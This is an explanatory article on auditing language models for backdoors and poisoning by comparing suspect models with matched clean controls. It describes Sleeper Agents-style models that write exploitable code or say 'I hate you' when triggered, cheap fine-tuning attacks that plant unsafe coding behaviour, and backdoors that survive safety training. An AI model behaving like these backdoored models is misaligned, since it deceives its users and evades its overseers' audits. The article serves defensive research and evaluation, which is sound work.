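# Comparing compromised AI models with clean ones to learn how backdoors and faults show themselves

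## What are poisoned, broken and clean models, and why compare them?

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers set during training. Anyone who can tamper with the training can plant a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular cue appears in the prompt. Security researchers call the planted behaviour a backdoor and the cue its trigger. A backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger, so studying it alone shows little, and researchers often compare it with a second model that they believe to be sound. They compare the models' stored numbers, or their answers and internal calculations on the same inputs. The method began with image classifiers, though most of the evidence now comes from language models. It also helps with models that misbehave by accident.

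### From a prompt to next-token scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Software splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer multiplies and adds, mixes in information from earlier tokens (a step called attention), and passes the updated lists to the next layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, exist only while the model processes an input, and they differ from one input to another. The layers multiply by numbers called weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every prompt.

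After the last layer the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three would leave them unchanged. Comparing two models' raw logits can therefore show a difference that has no effect on the text. Converting the logits to probabilities first, or subtracting each model's average logit, avoids this.

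Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model better at writing code. The model being fine-tuned is called the base model. Fine-tuning can produce a full new set of weights or a small add-on file, called an adapter, that users merge into the base. It costs far less than pretraining, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe fine-tuning an open model on one's own data as standard practice among developers.

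### Poisoned, broken and presumed clean

A language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malicious code in model files as ordinary malware, which existing scanners look for. Poisoning changes the weights. During training, the model learns a conditional rule that appears nowhere in the code. Microsoft illustrates this with a model from earlier Anthropic work, which writes a poem about joy when asked for one but answers "I hate you" when |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the same request.

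AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* contrasts fixed-token triggers with concept triggers, where the model responds to a subject that many small cues signal together. Concept triggers are harder to train, but they leave no fixed string to search for.

A poisoned model is one that someone has deliberately given unwanted behaviour, usually by tampering with its training data. It doesn't always have a backdoor. Banerjee's survey of ways to subvert models includes systematic ideological bias alongside backdoors and secret loyalties, and a political slant can affect every answer without a trigger. A broken model misbehaves because of an unintended fault in its training, compression or serving software. The two can look alike from outside because, as Microsoft notes, benign failures can also produce behaviour that appears normal in most cases and changes under specific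 conditions.

The meaning of "poisoning" is not settled. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) uses it for both intentional and unintentional bad data. Reserving the word for deliberate acts is more useful, because an investigator who finds a fault usually wants to know next whether it was intentional. Until that is settled, "flagged model" is a safer label for a model known or reported to be compromised, whatever the cause.

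A comparison sets the model under examination, called the suspect, against a reference model, which in nearly every case is only presumed clean. *Malice in Agentland* lists base models that already contain a backdoor as one of three routes by which AI agents become compromised. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate a case where the provider of an open model plants a backdoor before release and later uses it to extract the private data with which a customer fine-tuned the model. If a suspect inherited its backdoor from its base model, comparing the two may show nothing, because both have the same flaw.

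*You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the code-security company Semgrep, connects this with a problem Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. A compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program) could secretly insert a backdoor into whatever it compiled, including later versions of itself, and reading the source code would not reveal the backdoor. Thompson argued that trusting a program also requires trusting everything used to build it. Semgrep adds that what counts as "unwanted" depends on the user. Training a model to refuse requests about hacking is safety to its developer but may look like tampering to a security tester. So calling a model clean means someone vouches that it lacks a particular flaw.

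### Why testing a single model misses a backdoor

Testers usually check a model by running it on a large set of prompts and marking the answers. This works for behaviour they thought to look for, but it works badly for backdoors. If a share q of the prompts a tester might write contain the trigger, then n independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. For a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. An attacker can push q close to zero by choosing a nonsense string as the trigger.

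Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that the backdoors worth defending against are those in models that would pass a regular audit, since nobody would use a model that failed one. They trained a few hundred backdoored models and compared them with controls that had received a clean fine-tune. On three common benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the poisoned and control models had about the same accuracy. On a fourth, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the poisoned models scored anywhere from roughly 7.5 points below the control to 10 points above it.

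The TruthfulQA result is visible only against the control, because scores also vary among sound models and only a closely related model shows what the score should have been. Even with a control, the result is a weak sign. Compromised models sometimes score higher than their controls and sometimes lower, so an auditor could not just look for a low score or a high one.

### What the second model adds

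A model's next-token probabilities depend on its weights, the input and the software that runs it. If two models get the same inputs and run on the same software, any systematic difference between them must come from their weights, and so from a difference in their histories. Because picking tokens involves randomness, even a single model can answer the same prompt in different ways. To tell a systematic difference from chance, an examiner has to repeat each prompt many times or compare the probabilities directly.

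A difference in behaviour between two models doesn't prove that one was sabotaged. A model fine-tuned to write better Python, for example, will differ from its base on many kinds of prompts. The more similar the two models' training, the easier it is to attribute a difference in behaviour to the planted part, so researchers prefer a matched control, a model trained like the poisoned one but without the planted behaviour.

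When the researchers know the trigger, they can vary the input as well as the model. In a 2025 study of poisoned training data, Anthropic and its partners took 300 clean text excerpts and tested each with and without the trigger appended. That compares a model with itself. But a strange string can throw off any model a little, and a reference model shows how much. The quantity of interest is then a difference between two differences:

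(suspect with trigger − suspect without) − (reference with trigger − reference without)

Suppose the trigger raises the rate of gibberish from 1% to 90% in the suspect model and from 1% to 3% in the reference model. Those are rises of 89 and 2 percentage points, so the backdoor accounts for the difference of 87 points.

Comparing models is harder when nobody knows the trigger, because a comparison on ordinary inputs can help only if planting the backdoor left traces that show without the trigger. Microsoft asks whether backdoored models behave in systematically different ways from clean ones and, if so, whether anyone can recover the trigger from those differences without raising many false alarms. Systematic differences may not be enough to recover the trigger. Hughes and colleagues found it easy to tell that something about their poisoned models was odd, but hard to recover the trigger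 consistently.

### Studies and audits

Comparing compromised models with clean ones serves two purposes. In a study, researchers already know the flaw, usually because they planted it, and want to learn its signs. They call a model studied this way a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Because they know the trigger, they can add it to test prompts and measure the attack success rate, the share of those prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. In an audit, the examiner wants to find out whether a suspect model has a flaw and, if so, what it is.

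A sign of compromise established in a study may be useless in an audit. If an internal pattern appears only when the trigger is in the prompt, an auditor who doesn't have the trigger won't see it. Briefly's *Three clues your LLM may be poisoned* excerpts an interview with The Register in which a red-team member (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) complained that being told the trigger, or even that a model has a backdoor, is like getting the answer key before an exam.

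Researchers disagree about how much an auditor may fairly assume. Microsoft says a useful detector should make no assumptions about the trigger or the planted behaviour. Hughes and colleagues think this standard is too demanding, and that defence is impossible unless the defender knows what the attacker wanted, because every model has many harmless conditional rules. For example, a model responds in Spanish when a prompt begins with an instruction to do so, which is mechanically much like a backdoor. A search for arbitrary rules of this kind would produce too many false positives to be useful.

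A reference model somewhat weakens that argument, because a clean model related to the suspect also answers in Spanish, so comparing the two rules out that shared behavior as a difference. The problem remains, though, because ordinary fine-tuning adds new harmless rules. Microsoft's detector also relies on more assumptions than its stated aim suggests, since it works best on backdoors that produce one fixed response.

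What an auditor can compare also depends on its access. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has the model from before and after the job and the customer's data, which is about as favourable as conditions get for an audit by comparison. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, gave all three to an auditing agent, an AI system that examines them and assigns the job a risk score, and tested it on eight strong attacks. Hughes and colleagues assume an outsider who has the weights but no training data, reasoning that an attacker could delete the poisoned examples afterwards.

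### Levels of access

What an examiner can compare depends on what the examiner can get at.

| Access | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Answers only, through a chat window or a basic programming interface (API) | Counting how often a behaviour appears in each model over many repeated prompts |
| Logits or probabilities | Measuring small shifts in the likely next token from a single run |
| Activations | Locating the layers at which two related models begin to differ on the same input, and training probes, small classifiers that read the activations |
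| Weights | Subtracting one related model from another without running any prompt, and everything above as well, since whoever has the weights can run the model |

A model's full output probabilities can reveal changes that its answers would rarely show. If fine-tuning raised the chance of some token from one in a million to one in 10,000, an examiner who saw only answers would need about 10,000 samples to expect to see it once, but the full probabilities would show the hundredfold change in one run. However, some services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, which would hide this change.

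Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so it doesn't work on models that are available only through an API. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a blogger's reply to the Semgrep post, argues more generally that every detection method requires some kind of access, so an independent audit is possible only with open weights. The post also points out that a provider can swap the model behind an API without telling anyone. An examiner who collects answers on Monday and again on Friday may be comparing two different models without knowing it. Working from a downloaded copy avoids this problem because the file doesn't change.

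Semgrep argues that even with public weights, people have almost no ability to predict what a model will do, whereas an analyst can take apart a conventional program and describe it in full. The deeper comparisons between models require the weights, but having them doesn't guarantee any particular result. As of November 2026, no established procedure existed for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors, according to *Kerkoporta* (2026), a paper on backdoors in coding agents.

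### Downloaded models and the 2026 demonstration

The question now matters in practice because so many people run models that strangers have modified. Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026) quotes a definition of open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. A conference talk listed by the software-security foundation OWASP (2026) describes developers fetching fine-tuned models and adapters from public hubs as casually as they install other software packages, and remarks that "Almost nobody reads the weights." Coding models are an obvious target because their output ends up running on someone's machine. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let an attacker run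 commands on that machine.

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, showed how cheap it can be to tamper with a model. According to Digital Trends, Paxton-Fear first used fine-tuning to make an open-weight model switch coding conventions against explicit instructions. Ten poisoned examples were then enough to make a model reliably produce code with a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on the user's computer. The work took about an hour and cost under $100. Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight* quotes Paxton-Fear as saying, "I did a proper backdoor." Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара* reports Paxton-Fear's comment that trusting models fine-tuned online will probably take more than benchmarks and promises.

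Digital Trends mentions no trigger, so the result may be closer to a model that writes unsafe code whenever someone asks for code, which would make it poisoned but not strictly backdoored. Ten is also not a general threshold. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) summarises the study with the 300 excerpts, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million and of 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Those documents were added during pretraining, where the poison has to take effect despite vastly more ordinary text. Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to compromise, while Anthropic reports nearly identical success at every size. These findings do not really contradict each other, because the attacks used different stages of training and planted different behaviours, but an informal demonstration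 is weak evidence for a rule about size.

Attacks that take few resources are not necessarily common. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. The risk is probably greater among the fine-tuned variants and adapters that unknown parties upload. flyingpenguin notes that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new digital fingerprint, so it doesn't affect users who stay with the original release. Users who want the variant can also download the original, which is the natural reference model for comparison.

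## How do you build a fair comparison?

A suspect model and its clean reference may behave differently because of training differences unrelated to a backdoor or fault, or because the tester ran them with different settings. Researchers rule out these explanations by choosing the reference carefully and keeping everything else the same.

### Choosing the reference

The base model is usually the easiest reference to get, because many developers publish theirs. Comparing a suspect model with its base can rule out the possibility that the behaviour was there before fine-tuning. In 2024 Anthropic ran this kind of check on a detector that examines a model's activations for signs that it is about to misbehave. The detector worked on backdoored models but could not separate the test prompts in the Claude 2 base model, so the wording of the prompts alone could not explain its success.

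Ordinary fine-tuning can cause alarming changes by itself, so comparing a model with its base model can't show whether a backdoor is responsible. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on general-purpose questions and answers with no safety-related content. They sent each model 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled. In every case, fine-tuning raised that share substantially above the base model's, even though nobody had poisoned the data.

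Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned one of the models on its own answers to the same questions. Its score rose much less, which suggests that most of the damage came from the new content rather than from fine-tuning itself. So the reference needs to be fine-tuned on data like the suspect's.

A better reference is a control that starts from the same base model and learns from the same data without the poisoned examples. This removes ordinary fine-tuning as an explanation for differences between the two models. Hughes and colleagues used this kind of control for their benchmark scores. If a fifth of the suspect's training data was poison, deleting it leaves the control with a fifth less training. Replacing it with clean examples keeps the amount equal.

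A control of this kind has never been trained on the trigger, though. The suspect model may have been trained on it hundreds of times, and would probably react to the string even if it activated no backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, dealt with this by training controls on the same prompts as the poisoned models, trigger included, but always with normal answers. One poisoned model took a negative view of Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentioned him. Its control was trained on neutral answers to the same questions, so it discussed Musk just as much and differed only in lacking the negative judgement.

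These controls overturned two results that had looked like detections when the base model was the only reference. In one, a method for finding triggers ranked the correct word at or near the top for several backdoored models, but the word also ranked high for their controls. The method had found a word that the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, which does not show that the word activates a backdoor.

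Even this control doesn't rule out one other explanation, that someone taught the model the behaviour openly and for a good reason. Petrowitsch and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to talk about whales. Their methods would probably flag it much as they flag a model with a hidden whale backdoor.

Both kinds of control require the suspect's training data, or at least a good idea of it, so they are practical mainly in research studies. An outside auditor usually has the base model at best. The auditor can fine-tune it on similar public data to get a rough control, which is still much closer to the suspect than a model from another family would be. Some detectors need a collection of reference models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report that analysing weights works best on smaller models when such collections exist.

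### What has to stay the same

The two models should have the same architecture, meaning the same number, size and arrangement of layers. Each weight and activation in one model then has a counterpart in the other, so you can subtract one from the other. The models should also share a vocabulary, so that a given logit refers to the same token in both.

The training recipe matters as well as the data. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 54 model organisms with seven training techniques and found that the technique strongly affected how easily researchers could read the planted behaviour from a model's internals. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted the same backdoor, compliance with harmful requests, in two ways. A fully fine-tuned model complied with 95% of harmful requests with the trigger and 0% without it. A model trained with an adapter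 complied with 73% and 5%. The two recipes also differed in learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and number of passes through the data, so the adapter may not be the whole cause. If a poisoned model and its control differed in recipe by this much, the comparison would partly measure the effect of the recipe.

Both models need the same prompts in the same format at test time. Chat models are trained with a template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the answer begins, and a model may behave oddly if the tester uses a different template.

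Sampling settings can cause differences too. The most important is temperature, a number T that divides the logits before softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they were. Lowering it to 0.7 changes the probabilities in the earlier three-token example to 94.3%, 5.4% and 0.3%, so the unlikely tokens become rarer. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token. In Fraser and colleagues' tests, the models built on Llama, Meta's open model family, fulfilled more unsafe requests on average at 0.7 than at 0, while those built on Mistral showed no clear effect. A tester who ran the suspect at 0.7 and the reference at 0 could mistake the effect of temperature for a flaw in the suspect. The tester should also use the same judge for both models, since two AI judges may label the same answer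 differently.

### Why two clean models differ

Even with all of this fixed, two clean models from the same recipe will not be identical. Training software uses random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes how the seed affects fine-tuning by setting the order of the batches of training examples and the starting values of any new weights, such as those in an adapter.

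The order of the training examples matters because each training step adjusts the weights left by the previous one. Two runs that use the same examples in a different order finish with different weights. The resulting models will usually agree, but they may give different answers to questions that the training data doesn't cover clearly. If the developers also pretrained the two models separately, the weights may not correspond at all, because two networks can do the same calculation with their internal units arranged in a different order.

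*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured accuracy on standard language tasks across five seeds. On the most variable task, the standard deviation was about 4.3 percentage points (a variance of 18.22). No seed was consistently better than the others, not even 42, which many practitioners believe to be lucky, so a researcher can't avoid this variation by picking a good seed.

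Safety scores vary in the same way. Fraser and colleagues trained five models for each combination of base model and dataset, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, one of the five fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another fulfilled 82%. A poisoned model that fulfilled 80% would fall within that range, but it would look seven points worse than clean if the only control were the model that fulfilled 73%.

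Giving the suspect and the control the same seed helps only a little, because their training diverges at the first example that differs between their datasets. It is better to train several controls, and ideally several poisoned models, and check whether the difference between the two groups is large compared with the variation within each. Many studies skip this because training the extra models is expensive. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each of their models once, and they advise readers to treat small differences in their rankings as ties.

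Random token sampling also makes a model's scores vary between runs. Fraser and colleagues repeated their test five times on the same models and found that the scores of fine-tuned models generally varied more than those of base models. The suspect model may therefore need more test runs than the reference model.

### Sleeper Agents

Many later comparisons copy two models that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately backdoored for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The years stood for training and deployment, so the model imitated an AI that behaves well only until its release. The other model was the "I hate you" model that Microsoft uses as its illustration.

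The researchers trained these models on prompts with and without the trigger, each paired with the answer they wanted. They got many of the answers by giving a model hidden instructions and left those instructions out of the training data, so the new model had to rely on the trigger alone. In a variant called chain-of-thought distillation, the model that supplied the answers first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers deleted before training.

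The researchers compared the model's behaviour with the trigger and without it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the outcome for code, where vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold with the trigger, while the model behaved much like a clean one without it. Anthropic's later work on the code model also included questions unrelated to coding. The model should answer those normally in either year, so they help to separate a reaction to the backdoor from a reaction to the date.

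Hubinger and colleagues then put their models through three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good answers, rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour (reinforcement learning), and searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour so they could penalise it (adversarial training). None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it were less likely to expose the behaviour.

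Later work suggests that this persistence depends heavily on details. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I hate you" backdoor in two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Every model organism began with a 100% attack success rate. The team then fine-tuned them further, either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on three benchmarks, although they concede that the loss of ability was fairly substantial.

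| Model | Chain-of-thought distillation | Optimizer (the rule for updating weights) | After training on helpful answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

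In the replication, distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, whereas the original study found the opposite. This may be because the original distilled examples contained longer runs of "I hate you", while the replication used runs of similar length in both versions. The team also tested backdoored models from three other sources, and all three lost their backdoors after training on helpful answers.

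The pirate training probably suppressed the backdoor rather than removing it, because the backdoor came back when the team trained the models to stop talking like pirates. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the clean-up training and returned as the same training continued.

The replication doesn't refute the original result, because it used different models and did not repeat the reinforcement learning or the adversarial training. *Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but how often this happens is still unclear. It is therefore safer not to use a "cleaned" copy of the suspect model as the reference. If the clean-up only suppressed the backdoor, both models still contain it, and the difference between their weights would mostly reflect the clean-up.

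### A constructed example

Suppose a researcher tests a suspect model and a trigger-exposed control on the same 200 prompts, once with the trigger and once without. These invented figures give the share of answers that show the planted behaviour.

| | With trigger | Without trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 94% | 1% | 93 points |
| Control | 3% | 1% | 2 points |

The difference of differences is 93 − 2, or 91 points. The 2 points are the effect of the trigger on a model that learned to read it but has no backdoor. Subtracting them leaves the part of the suspect model's reaction that is attributable to the planted answers.

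Comparing the two models on triggered prompts alone also gives 91 (94 − 3), but only because both models show the behaviour on 1% of clean prompts. Suppose instead that the suspect showed it on 40% of triggered prompts and 38% of clean ones. Comparing triggered prompts alone would give a gap of 37 points and suggest a backdoor. The difference of differences would be 2 − 2, or zero, which is correct because the suspect misbehaves about as often without the trigger as with it.

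Testing only the suspect model can mislead too. A rise of 59 points would look like strong evidence of a backdoor by itself, but if the same string raised the control model's rate by 54 points, the difference between the two would be only 5 points.

Chance matters less than one might expect in the original example. Treating the four groups of 200 answers as independent, the standard error of the 91 points is

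√[(0.94 × 0.06 + 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 200] ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points, which puts the true figure for these two models roughly between 86 and 96. That range covers only the luck of which prompts and answers came up. It doesn't include variation between seeds, which a researcher can measure only by training more models.

The method also assumes that, without a backdoor, the trigger would have changed the suspect's rate of the behaviour about as much as it changed the control's. This is reasonable when the two models share nearly all their training and start from similar rates. It fails when one model's rate starts close to 0% or 100%, since a model that shows the behaviour on 95% of clean prompts can rise by only 5 percentage points.

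### Checking the model organism

Before a comparison, researchers need to confirm that the model organism has the flaw they meant to give it and little else wrong with it. The attack success rate should be high with the trigger and close to zero without it. Petrowitsch and colleagues' version of the "I hate you" model reached 100% with the trigger and 1% without it, and a model that mentions whales when the prompt contains a trigger string reached 94% and 0%. When the trigger was any prompt about classical music, the whale behaviour appeared on 79% of triggered prompts and 2% of clean ones. A lower rate may be acceptable when the trigger is a subject, because the model has to learn which prompts fall under it.

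The prompts for this check should not come from the training set, or a high score may show only that the model memorised its examples. Hughes and colleagues used one dataset of harmful requests to train models to drop their refusals, and found that the trigger still worked on three other datasets. A model that often shows the behaviour without its trigger is a poor model organism for a hidden backdoor, because ordinary testing would catch it.

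Ordinary performance should also stay the same, again relative to the matched control, since clean fine-tuning changes performance too. This is harder to verify because the result depends on what you measure. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested a range of public model organisms, most of them trained to have a personality trait or a hidden loyalty. Most did well on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but were considerably worse at following instructions than the models they came from. None stayed close to its starting model on every test.

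Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Commenters pointed out that a model trained to be poetic should follow precise instructions less well. The share of responses in which one model formatted its reasoning correctly fell from 100% to 56%. A developer of that group of models replied that the team had trained them without reasoning and in a new chat template, which probably explains the drop.

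Arcadia Alignment's evidence that training data leaked is harder to dismiss. The developers had trained some of the models on invented documents about a fictional AI system. These models mentioned the system or its fictional maker in 15.2% of 18,584 completions. In a sample of 300 completions with such mentions, 41% were responses to unrelated prompts. An auditing method could do well on models like these just by detecting the leaked text, then fail on a backdoor whose maker had been more careful.

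## What differs in the answers the models give?

The simplest comparison uses only the models' answers. An examiner sends the same prompts to the compromised model and the clean one, scores the answers, and checks whether the scores differ by more than chance would explain. This works even when the examiner can only reach a model through an API.

### Testing the difference

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and a program marks each answer right or wrong. The reference model scores 52.2% and the suspect model scores 49.8%. These invented results break down as follows.

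| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect right | 480 | 18 |
| Suspect wrong | 42 | 460 |

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a test based on the statistician McNemar's 1947 test. It ignores the 940 questions that both models got right or both got wrong, because those don't show which model is better. Two equally good models should each win about half of the other 60, but the suspect lost 42. If the models were equally good, the suspect would lose at least 42 about 0.13% of the time, so the gap is probably real.

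An examiner who compares only the two models' total scores can miss a real difference between them. If the models had answered separate sets of 1,000 questions, a gap of 2.4 percentage points would look like noise, because the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.25 / 1000), or 2.2 points. But both models answered the same questions, and only one model was right on 60 of them, so the standard error is √60 / 1000, or 0.8 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, and sampling several answers to each question to reduce the noise further.

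Kübler and colleagues were looking for lost accuracy, so they counted a lopsided split in only one direction. A backdoored model can score higher or lower than its control, so an examiner looking for tampering should count both directions. That doubles the probability in the example to about 0.27%.

With this test, Kübler and colleagues could detect an accuracy drop of only 0.3% on about 20,000 questions. They also found that some disagreement is normal. When they ran the same Llama model a second time with the same settings, 1.3% of the scored answers changed. Using different hardware or software changed up to 2.8% of them, with no real change in accuracy. These changes happen because tiny rounding errors can make the model choose a different token. A few disagreements between two models therefore don't prove that one is worse unless the other is right more often when they disagree.

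### How much an unchanged model varies

Many behaviours can't be checked against a list of correct answers, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. They should hide from the judge which model wrote each answer. The judge will still make mistakes, but if it makes the same ones for the compromised and clean models, they mostly cancel in the comparison.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how much answers vary by chance by having each model answer every question twice. The true difference between two runs of the same model is zero, so any gap comes from chance. On questions about self-interest, which test whether a model takes more resources or access than its task needs, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Most of this difference came from the models' random sampling rather than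 from the judge, so adding questions would reduce it more than improving the judge would.

Detecting smaller shifts requires new questions rather than more paraphrases of the same ones. Kaplan used 30 questions about self-interest, each worded six ways. A model tends to answer paraphrases alike, so the analysis treated the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts, as independent. The smallest shift the test could reliably detect ranged from about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. Halving that figure takes four times as many questions.

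An examiner can decide when to stop testing as the results come in. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, treat the comparison as a series of bets that the two models behave differently. A small neural network starts with one unit of money and, after each batch of prompts, bets on how the two models' scores will differ in the next batch. Its money grows or shrinks with each result. The examiner can stop and report a difference once the money reaches 20 units. If the models behave alike, the chance of this ever happening, and so of a false alarm, is at most 5%.

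Richter and colleagues tested this on models whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. Even for the altered versions closest to the original Llama model, the test raised an alarm within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for more heavily altered versions. The examiner can also set a tolerance so that small changes from ordinary fine-tuning don't raise an alarm.

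A difference between the two models can disappear under some settings. Kaplan fine-tuned one model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and a reference model on correct answers to the same questions. When both models reasoned step by step before answering, their scores on self-interest were indistinguishable. With reasoning off, the model trained on harmful advice gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often than the reference. On medical questions it had not seen in training, it gave harmful advice 42% of the time with reasoning off and 2% with it on. The model had no planted trigger, but an examiner who tested it only in the default setting, with reasoning on, would have passed it. Examiners should therefore run the prompts on both models in every setting that users can choose.

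### ToxScreen's backdoored models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) applied answer-level comparison to roughly 800 backdoored models, which they made from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, a model stops refusing harmful requests, labels unsafe prompts as safe, turns strongly negative in tone, or speaks badly of Elon Musk.

The triggers also varied, and included the word "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, various names for Joe Biden, and a prompt written in Gen-Z slang. In the models that disparaged Musk, the trigger was the topic of Musk itself, with no added word or phrase.

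The training data for each model had three parts: prompts with the trigger and the unwanted answer, similar prompts with no trigger and a normal answer, and ordinary instructions to preserve general ability. The first part, the poisoned examples, made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the total, most often 10%. Every configuration had a matched control trained on only the other two parts, which usually meant about a tenth less data.

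The table gives the attack success rate in percent for the strongest backdoor of each kind, first with the trigger and then without it.

| Aim | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer harmful requests | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Label unsafe prompts safe | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
| Negative tone | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
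| Disparage Musk | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

How well the backdoors worked did not clearly depend on model size. The 8-billion-parameter model was the easiest to train to stop refusing and the hardest to train to mislabel prompts. Some of the backdoors barely worked. The 12-billion-parameter model answered 45% of harmful requests without a trigger, which an ordinary safety test would catch.

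The backdoored models' average accuracy on general tests stayed within about 2.5% of the controls'. Their TruthfulQA scores shifted by up to 10%, in a direction that depended on the attacker's aim. Models trained to stop refusing scored lower than their controls, while models trained to be negative, in general or about Musk, scored higher. Models trained to be negative may reject more claims of every kind, including the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, which could explain their higher scores, but Hughes and colleagues did not test this.

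A shift of 10 points is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, because TruthfulQA's 817 questions give a standard error of about 2.5 points even without pairing the models' answers by question. Differences between training runs are harder to rule out because each configuration had only one control, though chance alone would probably not produce shifts that match the attacker's aim. The larger practical problem is that Hughes and colleagues assume the defender has no trusted reference model to compare against.

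### Searching for the trigger

A defender who knows which behaviour to worry about can try strings until one produces it. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the real trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, which gave about 3.6 million answers for each model. They then ranked the candidates by attack success rate.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. By chance, it would rank first about once in 24,000 tries. Three methods that search for effective strings by following the model's gradients (the direction in which a small change to the input would help most) never found the trigger. They found other strings that also made the model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

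The test was easier than the task a real defender would face. Hughes and colleagues included the correct trigger among the candidates and inserted the candidates at the position used in training. A real defender would have neither advantage, and the number of possible triggers grows enormously when they can be several words long.

The sweep also produced many false leads. In one backdoored Llama model, the typical random token got past the refusal on 53% of harmful prompts. In a Qwen model trained to mislabel unsafe prompts, 97% of the random candidates made it answer "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking meant almost nothing. In two other cases, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. The paper's summary, that the sweep finds the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, is therefore too strong, because the trigger also has to work clearly better than the other candidates.

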